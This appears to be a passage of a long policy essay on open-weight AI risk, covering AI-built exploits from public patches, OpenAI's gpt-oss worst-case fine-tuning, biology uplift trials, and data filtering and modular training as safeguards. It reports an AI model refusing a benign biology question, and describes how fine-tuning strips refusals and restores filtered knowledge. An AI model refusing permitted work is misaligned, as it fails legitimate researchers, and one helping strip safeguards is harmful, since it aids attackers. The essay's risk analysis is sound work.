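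In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (30 October), Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" was probably the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He thought a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance was a poor indicator, because that industry has always had hacks. In *AI #192*, Mowshowitz (2026) observed that red teamers and white hats, who attack systems to get them fixed, had carried out most of the important break-ins so far. He considered this lucky and did not expect it to last.

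An open-source project like Firefox often publishes the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and anyone who reads the fix can work out what was broken. Security specialists call this interval the patch gap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for six recent Firefox releases. For roughly $1,000 of computing per release, the model built a web page that could read the files and steal the saved passwords of anyone who visited it with that version.

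The patch gap is an old weakness, but exploiting it used to take a specialist. It also creates a problem for programs like Project Glasswing, because each flaw that defenders fix in public gives attackers a hint they can use until users install the update. Lambert correctly replies that an attacker with a working exploit still has to get people to visit the page, but criminals have been doing that for decades.

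By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was also reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

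### Why nobody can say what GLM-5.3 did

The rise began in September, after the weights came out on 25 August, but the release is not the only possible cause. Over the same months, closed models improved, the tools that let a model act on its own got better, and defenders published an unusual number of flaws. In the week of Z.ai's announcement, before anyone could download GLM-5.3, Axios was already reporting that researchers had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

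The British description gives some reason to doubt that GLM-5.3 was the main cause. GLM-5.3 is especially good at writing attacks that used to need an expert. If nearly all the attacks were ordinary ones that good practice would stop, a weaker and cheaper model could have handled many of them. In AISI's price comparison, a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But attackers may save their best exploits for targets that don't report to anyone, so the description doesn't rule out GLM-5.3 as the main cause.

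Settling the matter would require knowing which model each attacker used, what it contributed, and whether the attacker could have managed without it. The developer of a closed model can answer at least the first two questions. Anthropic could describe the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in detail because the attackers had used its servers. Even when criminals buy resold access, their requests pass through the developer's systems, so the developer can study them and close the account.

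Nobody keeps such a record for a model that runs on an attacker's own machine, and a careful criminal will avoid the commercial hosts. Download counts don't show who downloaded the model or why, and people can copy it, modify it and pass it on under another name. The victim usually can't tell either. Hugging Face had its attacker's log and still guessed wrong until OpenAI came forward.

This skews the public evidence, because a company may notice misuse of its closed model and publish a report, while misuse of an open model mostly goes unreported. A count of documented cases will therefore make closed models look worse than they are, and open ones better. In July, Saxe (2026) argued in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers were unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams would watch and block them. The trade in resold access suggests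 that some attackers accept that risk, but nobody can count how many prefer open models.

Hosts of open models could narrow the gap a little by sharing what they learn about abuse. Police could also help by recording which model files are on the servers they seize from attackers, though neither step would produce a full count.

### What defenders have done with it

Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". On the day of the announcement, it opened a public register of more than 2,400 flaws that its GLM models had found. The flaws included some in the Linux kernel and in VMware and Apache software, and over 1,000 were high or critical in severity. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for their maintainers.

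As with Anthropic's figures, the number of flaws found is not the number fixed. By 18 August Z.ai had disclosed only 53 of the 2,436 entries, according to noze, and many had come from outside partners. Z.ai is also sending machine-made reports to the same volunteers, which adds to the queue that Glasswing had already created.

The stronger argument for the release is that defenders can use the weights in private, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. A company can now search its own unpublished code for flaws in the same way. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders benefit, but conclude that the release significantly increased what malicious actors can do. Saxe thinks defenders gain more than attackers, because there are far more of them, they have more computing power, and they can check software before it ships. He adds that skilled attackers could already get into almost any organisation,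 so they have less to gain from a better tool.

Saxe's argument fits a software company better than a dental practice, which has no spare computing power and releases no software. No one can test the argument by counting cases, because the usage data that would show the benefits and harm of an open release is missing. A bank that used GLM-5.3 to find and repair 50 flaws in its own systems, for example, has no reason to announce it, and Z.ai would never know.

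## OpenAI's gpt-oss and laboratory trials: measuring what a release adds

Nobody can count what criminals did with GLM-5.3, so a developer who wants to know the effects of an open release has to estimate them beforehand. OpenAI tried this in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since GPT-2. Before releasing the weights that August, OpenAI used training to make the larger model as dangerous as it could, then compared it with models that people could already use.

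The comparison matters because a model that explains something dangerous adds little harm if older models or a library explain it just as well. Researchers call the harm it does add its marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of the report that Bengio chairs, described a broad consensus that people should judge open models this way. Written as a difference between two probabilities, it is

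$$\text{marginal risk} = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{release}) - P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no release})$$

If the chance of a serious attack over the next year is 5% when the developer keeps the weights private and 6% when it publishes them, the marginal risk of publishing is one percentage point. The marginal risk can be negative if the release helps defenders more than attackers.

Nobody can observe both numbers, because the developer either publishes the weights or doesn't. Kapoor and colleagues therefore split the estimate into six steps. One of the cases they work through is sexual images of real people, made without their consent:

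1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out. Here it is mostly individuals and online groups who alter pictures of people they know.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a Telegram bot running older software had produced over 100,000 such images.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can take images down, and a non-profit coordinates removals between them.
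4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In this case they do, because someone with no special skill can use a version that another person has adapted, and there are documented victims.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition. The models run on a phone or a laptop, so getting them out of circulation isn't feasible, but acting against people who distribute versions made for this purpose is.
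6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. For example, better safeguards on future models would not stop anyone from misusing the ones already released.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in February 2024 that open models added considerable risk here, but little in the automated search for software flaws, where attackers already had other tools and defenders could use the same models. For software flaws, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. That assumption became much less safe once anyone could download GLM-5.3.

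They also checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the analyses incomplete. Those six studies may still be right about the danger, but on their own they don't show that open models increased it. The framework offers no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, and it covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

### Ten releases of one point each

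Suppose again that the chance of a serious attack starts at 5%. Ten developers then publish open models in turn, each a little more capable than the last, and each release adds one percentage point. Every developer can truthfully say that its model added only one point to the risk that was already there. After the tenth release the chance is 15%. If $P_0$ is the chance at the start and $P_i$ the chance after release number *i*, the small differences add up to the whole one:

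$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} (P_i - P_{i-1}) = P_{10} - P_0 = 10 \text{ points}$$

The numbers are invented, but Bengio and colleagues warn of the same effect, where increases that each look acceptable add up to a large one. The total reaches ten points only if each model gives attackers something new. Ten near-copies of one model would add about one point in total.

One remedy is to compare a new model with the tools available on a fixed date, as well as with the latest rival. In its system card for the closed model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measures help with chemical and biological weapons against the tools available in 2023. By that standard, the tenth developer in the example would have to report ten points. A limit on total risk would also work, though somebody would have to decide where to set it.

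### Why testing the released version is not enough

Developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. In OpenAI's paper on its gpt-oss tests, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that refusal rates describe only the version the developer released.

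Anyone who has a model's weights can train away its refusals, and the model usually still has the knowledge it would need to answer. When OpenAI did this to gpt-oss, refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model could still do as well on general tests as before.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides potential attackers into four groups, from ordinary users who use the model unmodified to organisations with resources similar to a developer's. But ordinary users can also download altered versions that more skilled people share. Casper and colleagues report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

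A test of the released version therefore shows only the minimum an attacker could get out of the model. To estimate the maximum, the developer has to try what an attacker would try.

### What OpenAI found

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They removed gpt-oss's refusals and trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser. They trained a separate version on hacking puzzles from security competitions. OpenAI did not release either version.

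For biology, they compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3, also with its refusals removed, and with three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For hacking, they compared it only with o3.

| Test | Trained gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
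| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About level | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
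| Simulated networks, without hints | Both failed every one | Not compared |

The non-profit SecureBio ran the four outside tests together with OpenAI. In hacking, the extra training barely helped. The model failed mostly through ordinary mistakes, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach, rather than a lack of security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching source code in private, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

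OpenAI tested whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach that level in biology, chemistry or hacking, even when trained with OpenAI's own tools. OpenAI published the weights, though Wallace and colleagues conceded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models could already do.

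### How far to trust the result

One flaw in the comparison made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. OpenAI gave its own model extra training and a browser but tested the rival open models mostly as they came, so an attacker who put the same work into Kimi K2 would have closed some of the gap. This flaw makes the conclusion about marginal risk more believable.

Other flaws, by contrast, may have led the study to underestimate what a patient attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues had little specialist training data, used simple tools, and did not try to restore the biology texts that OpenAI had cut from the original training data, though that cut seems to have made little difference to what the model knew.

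Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis. If OpenAI had released the same weights before those models appeared, the release's marginal risk would have been higher. A developer can therefore pass the test more easily by waiting for a rival to release first.

In a thesis on testing open models before release, Zhang notes that the best models, open and closed, came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts on the test of practical knowledge. Zhang also warns that results about marginal risk can mislead, because developers rarely share a baseline, and quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger's objection to safety tests in general: "They cannot show that it is safe." Krueger's objection applies to gpt-oss, because OpenAI showed only that one capable team, with a set budget and a few methods, failed to make the model highly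 dangerous.

Still, OpenAI asked the right question and published enough detail for others to dispute its answer. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of Z.ai, call tests of this kind a necessary step before an open release. They would allow unrestricted release only if the risk from altered versions is also acceptable, and would have developers test again after any important change in training or tools. Their framework appeared in November 2026, about three months after Z.ai released GLM-5.3. The framework's account of that release mentions the security partners' tests, but no attempt to train the model for harmful uses. If Z.ai made one, it would be useful to publish the results, since GLM-5.3 is far better at hacking than gpt-oss was.

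### Eight weeks in a laboratory

OpenAI's tests measured a model's knowledge. To find out whether that knowledge helps people do something, researchers have to observe people using the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a biology laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off.

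Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Staff told them what to achieve but not how. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did slightly worse, but too few people succeeded in either group for the difference to be meaningful. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

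Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few did, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

Weaker evidence suggested that AI helped somewhat. The AI group succeeded in growing cells more often than the others (68.8% compared with 55.3%) and about six days sooner. It also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect and even a lower chance of success.

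A modest gain at each step could still matter in a long project. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of a project's five steps, independently of the others. The chance of finishing is then about 3%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, the chance of finishing rises to about 8%, two and a half times as high. Real steps aren't independent, though, since someone with clumsy hands will struggle at all of them.

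The participants' experience suggests why the models didn't help more. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. It's easier to learn how to handle cells by watching someone do it than by reading a description. On the most technical task, the models often gave wrong answers, which are hard for beginners to notice. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

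A pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also compared volunteers using only the internet with volunteers using both the internet and OpenAI's older o1 model. Hong and colleagues list it among the hands-on studies with ten or fewer participants, which is too few to support firm conclusions.

### The same models at a desk

Models from the same period helped novices a great deal with computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology questions and computing tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten people without a science background worked on written questions for two months, using AI for some questions but not others. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each.

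Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who worked without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so some participants would have scored higher by copying the model's answer. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

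The effect is too large to dismiss just because the trial was small and participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. The most likely reason for the gap between the two trials is that a model can produce a complete written answer but can help with only part of a laboratory task.

Britain's AI Security Institute found an effect of similar size on planning. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. A feasible plan is a real advance for a novice, who must still carry it out.

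### What developers have tried themselves

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic. It listed none for Meta, DeepSeek or Zhipu (now Z.ai), which all publish open models and so have the most reason to know what a release would add before they make it.

Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang, Knight and colleagues call Claude's help in these trials notable and say it contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4.

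Anthropic ran further trials for Mythos Preview in 2026 with people who had doctorates in biology, again using a version without safeguards. It reports better results than before on planning work with a difficult virus already described in the scientific literature. In another exercise, participants had to construct a catastrophic scenario. Every plan produced by the participants, or by the model working alone, had critical flaws, whereas experts in the field consistently produced largely feasible plans. Anthropic concluded that the model multiplies abilities people already have. The company could not say with confidence whether the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, so it applied strong classifiers.

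These trials used stronger models and more skilled people than the Boston trial, but they tested plans on paper. Anthropic also designed the trials and decided what the results meant for its own product.

### Why a null result from 2025 doesn't settle the question

Most participants in the Boston laboratory used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months later. By the US government's measure, the open model GLM-5.2 had roughly caught up with GPT-5.2 by June, so anyone can now download a model that is stronger overall than the ones in the trial.

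Later models may also make fewer of the errors that held participants back. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls the evidence on laboratory work mixed, but cites a finding that current leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA. People are also getting better at using the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

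None of this shows that a repeat of the trial would turn out differently. Laboratory skill may still be the main obstacle, and a better written answer doesn't give anyone hands-on practice. The trial's organizers also supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial left out the stage where a DNA supplier might refuse an order.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Someone trained in a neighbouring field already knows how to handle the equipment, catches more of a model's mistakes and asks better questions. The review suggests that such people could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. If so, a model could help them cause harm well before it is of much use to an undergraduate.

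These trials are also hard to use for deciding on a release, because they compare AI with the internet and so measure the combined effect of all available models. To measure what one new open model adds, the control group would need the best model that people can already download. The difference between the groups would then probably be small, and detecting it would take a very large trial. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 6% would require roughly 8,000 people in each group, about a hundred times as many as Hong and colleagues had. For single releases, developers will therefore have to keep relying on comparisons like OpenAI's, which they can finish before publishing the weights but which don't test people using the model.

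## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out of an open model

Removing gpt-oss's refusals left its knowledge intact. A developer can try to avoid this by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has little dangerous knowledge even if someone removes its refusals. Everyone can still download the model, and the developer restricts only what it learns.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the main public test of this idea. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford University, trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons.

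### How the filter worked

The researchers did not handle real weapons knowledge. They used a public test called WMDP-Bio, whose questions cover harmless facts that lie close to dangerous ones, such as which viruses are good at carrying genes into cells. They then filtered the training text in stages:

1. An existing language model, Llama 3.3 70B, went through thousands of scientific papers on the worrying topics and listed technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing.
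2. Software searched every training document for these terms. Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two of them and passed without further checks.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scored the rest. It rejected a document if it put the chance of unwanted content at just over 1% or more.

The whole process added 0.83% to the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and threw out every document with two blocked terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that many of those were harmless.

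Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. Kimi K3 is about 400 times as large, so these models were small even for open ones.

WMDP-Bio is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately. The table shows an unfiltered model and two filtered ones. The "mixed" model used the strict filter for most of its training and the classifier for the final phase.

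| Test | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Mixed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat-related questions, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biothreat-related questions, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they rated each answer separately. On multiple choice, they scored above the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because test-taking tricks still work on some questions. Some general scores rose slightly and others fell slightly, so the filter did little visible damage elsewhere. But the unfiltered model didn't know much about the subject either, so the experiment can't show how much knowledge a filter would take away from a model that does.

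### How long the ignorance lasts

The researchers then simulated an attack by training the filtered models on the kind of papers they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and 305 million tokens. Defences that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper puts the improvement in resistance at about tenfold and calls the work a proof of concept.

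Deep Ignorance also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not teach the filtered models about biological threats. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model on patient notes is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

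Ten thousand steps is still not much. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard would take less than $100 of computing. That may be too low, because the filtered models still performed well below the unfiltered one when the attack ended, according to The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*. But a serious attacker could afford even ten times that amount.

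The difficulty of finding the right texts to train on may be the better protection. Producing the WMDP tests and data cost over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. However, if one person assembles it and shares the retrained model, everyone else can get the missing knowledge by downloading that model.

Even the first attacker can restore the missing knowledge with little trouble if the removed data is public. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting what a mutation will do. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without any viral proteins. This made the largest model clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly changed its results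 for other proteins. Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, the retroviruses, and the filter made no clear difference for several others. Retraining on the missing sequences, which anyone can get from public databases, restored nearly all the lost performance for under $80.

This matters now because developers usually release specialised biology models with open weights. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that they have sometimes cited filtering to justify this. Filtering makes such a model less useful to someone who only downloads and runs it, but it's a poor justification if the release has to be safe against a person with $80 and some training in machine learning.

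An attacker does not always need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a scientific abstract containing each answer. The filtered models did well because they could still use the information they were given. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

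O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right text could also read it without a model. That is reassuring if the person needs one fact from an abstract, but less so if a strong model can read fifty papers, reconcile their methods and explain the result to a beginner.

### Attempts to make it last longer

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a model could still learn from the rest of a biography that contained one sentence about a drug. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents had a far smaller effect, equivalent to training with 1/30 of the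 compute. Both methods worked better on larger models.

Deep Ignorance also tested the common worry that a model has to understand a danger to refuse requests about it. The filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used some of the removed documents in training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical text, making the model worse at predicting it. For a model with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring it up to the level of an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about 20 times as much text, but still only the length of 15 or 20 novels.

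Teaching the model falsehoods worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the removed papers with wrong facts, then trained their own model on the rewritten papers. This often raised its scores on the dangerous topics, possibly because even false biology made it more familiar with the subject.

Nobody has shown publicly that any of this works in a model as large as the best open ones. The closest evidence is OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss, which was largely ineffective. Casper and colleagues think success may depend on details of the filter that developers rarely publish. Experimenting with those details is expensive, because a developer may not discover that a filter is bad until the end of a long training run, and then have to start again.

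### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

A filter works best on facts that appear in few documents and that a model can't work out from everything else it has read. For example, a model can't infer from general biology how a particular mutation changed a particular virus, because that is an experimental result. The papers that report such results are full of specialist words that a blocklist can catch. In the protein study, when Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families, the models did worse mainly on those families, which suggests that they couldn't fill the gap from related ones.

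Hacking depends much more on skill. To find a flaw, a model has to read code, work out what the programmer assumed, and think of an input that breaks the assumption. A programmer fixing a bug does the same. Even if a developer deleted every hacking manual from the training data, the model could still learn to attack software from its general knowledge of programming. Later training can also strengthen the skill. When Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 further to make GLM-5.3, its scores for writing attacks more than doubled. Removing the skill would also remove much of what makes the model useful for programming.

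The distinction is rough. Hacking includes some obscure facts, such as how a certain industrial controller behaves, and biology includes skills, such as working out why an experiment failed. A filter might remove the obscure facts but probably not the skills. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar reason why filtering does little against toxic language: a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive.

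### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering produces one model with the same gaps for every user. A developer that also wants to serve virologists has to train a second model, which is very expensive at the scale of the best models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to get both versions from a single training run. This work, by the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, is the modular training that Amodei mentioned in his July post.

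Their method, called GRAM, adds a small group of extra neurons, or module, to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject. On general text, the main part of the model learns as usual. On virology text, the main part and the virology module make predictions together, but the module always learns from the result and the main part learns only some of the time (half the time in the most realistic experiment). Virology therefore collects mostly in its module. For the parts of each layer involved, the output is

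$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{main}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_i$ is the module for subject *i*, and $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. With four subjects, one training run gives $2^4 = 16$ possible versions. A host could switch virology on for a vetted laboratory. Before releasing the weights, a developer would have to delete the module, because anyone could turn a mere switch back on.

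The realistic experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Removing a module worked about as well as never having trained on the subject, with little loss elsewhere. Producing five versions by filtering took five times as much computing. In further tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM stayed close to filtering, and the gap between versions with and without a subject widened as the models got larger.

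GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. The researchers labelled only half the training data, then measured how much of an ordinary model's training it would take to do equally well on the removed subjects. It was 60% for GRAM and 85% for filtering, where a lower figure means the model knew less about those subjects. Once a module has begun to specialise, it seems to absorb much of the unlabelled text on its subject too. This could be an advantage, since nobody can label trillions of words perfectly. GRAM's 60% is still far from zero, probably in part because predicting a virology paper mostly means predicting ordinary English.

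Roland and colleagues also tried to train the missing knowledge back into the model, and it resisted about as well as a filtered one. But they used only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge. They have not tested what happens when a developer turns the model into a chatbot, which takes a lot more training.

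In the cybersecurity experiment, the module learned from research papers about security, while the main part of the model kept its general programming code. Without the module, the model was worse at predicting security papers, but the experiment didn't measure whether it was also worse at finding flaws in software.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary and says the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. Others are pursuing the same goal. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a mixture-of-experts model, a common design in which only some parts of the network process each token. Thinking Machines, which develops the open Inkling models, describes its research on separating dangerous abilities from general intelligence in *A Safe Path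 to Open Weights* (2026).

### Knowledge that is absent and knowledge that is withheld

If a hosted model refuses a vaccine researcher's question, the researcher can explain the purpose, report a mistake or apply for verified access. None of this helps with a filtered model, because the model doesn't have the answer. It may also give a confident wrong answer instead of a refusal, which is worse for a doctor in a hurry. Rathi and Radford's filtered models still replied to ordinary health questions, but their answers were correct about a tenth as often.

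The researcher can supply the knowledge that a filtered model lacks, a remedy that a refusal doesn't offer. The model can work from papers in its prompt, and a laboratory can fine-tune it on its own collection without asking permission. An attacker would use the same two methods. They help a specialist, who already has the papers and can spot mistakes, much more than a student who doesn't know what to look for. Adding circuit breaking would make the model safer but would take away part of this remedy.

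A model that has the knowledge and judges each request can serve the researcher better, when it judges well. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a case from September in which a model judged badly. A molecular biologist asked six models how a laboratory method removes human DNA from patient samples, which makes microbes easier to detect. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open models answered, and the biologist graded the two best open answers at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%. This was one question with one grader, but the refusal is hard to defend. The models could search for papers and read them, so a filtered model might also have answered decently.

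Anthropic can correct that mistake, just as a host can repair a safeguard that is too weak. For example, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that, with the external classifiers off, an early version of OpenAI's model rarely refused requests about evading the screening of DNA orders, although earlier models had refused them. After SecureBio reported this, but before the public release on 17 November, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test. The classifiers had blocked the requests throughout. Whether a model withholds dangerous knowledge depends on its latest round of training, but if the model is hosted, somebody can check for failures and fix them.

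Downloading the weights reverses much of this advantage. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model to give hazardous answers only when its reply starts with a special marker, and to refuse otherwise. On a company's server, users can't add the marker, so the company could reserve it for people it trusts. Anyone running the model at home can add it with one line of code, whereas an attacker with a filtered model has to find the texts that were left out and retrain the model on them, or wait for somebody else to do so.

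The two approaches also burden different people. A judge that reacts to suspicious words can refuse anyone, including a patient asking about a lab result. A filter mostly affects people who work on the removed subject, and everyone else can use the model privately, with no account or record of their questions. Filtering is reasonable for a narrow subject that few people need and that could cause enormous harm, especially if specialists can use a complete version elsewhere. It would be a bad choice for computer security, where millions of programmers need the knowledge and the filter probably wouldn't remove the skill.

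Leaving dangerous knowledge out of one model does little, however, if other developers leave it in theirs. The open models in the biologist's test included Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download. If a developer leaves dangerous biology out of its next model, that release adds almost nothing to the risk, but an attacker will choose a model that has the knowledge. One careful developer cannot change that without cooperation from its rivals or a rule that binds them.

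## What governments have decided about open weights

Governments can bind every developer under their authority, but by December 2026 neither the United States nor the European Union nor China had forbidden developers to publish a model's weights. Each regulates something else instead:

| Authority | What it regulates | Status | Treatment of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | What the government buys and uses | In force for the military and intelligence agencies | Bars DeepSeek and some other Chinese AI |
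| White House | Hacking risks of new models, through voluntary review | Final since August 2026, text unpublished in mid-October | Reportedly exempt |
| European Union | Models on the European market | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Fewer duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk" |
| China | AI services offered to the Chinese public | In force | Developers may publish weights |

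### The United States: purchasing rules and a voluntary review

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights for the time being. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. The NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, judge it against thresholds, and restrict particular models if necessary. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a Commerce Department export rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of some closed models but excluded published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

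The government collects evidence, but sometimes too late to affect the release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026, 23 days after Z.ai published the weights.

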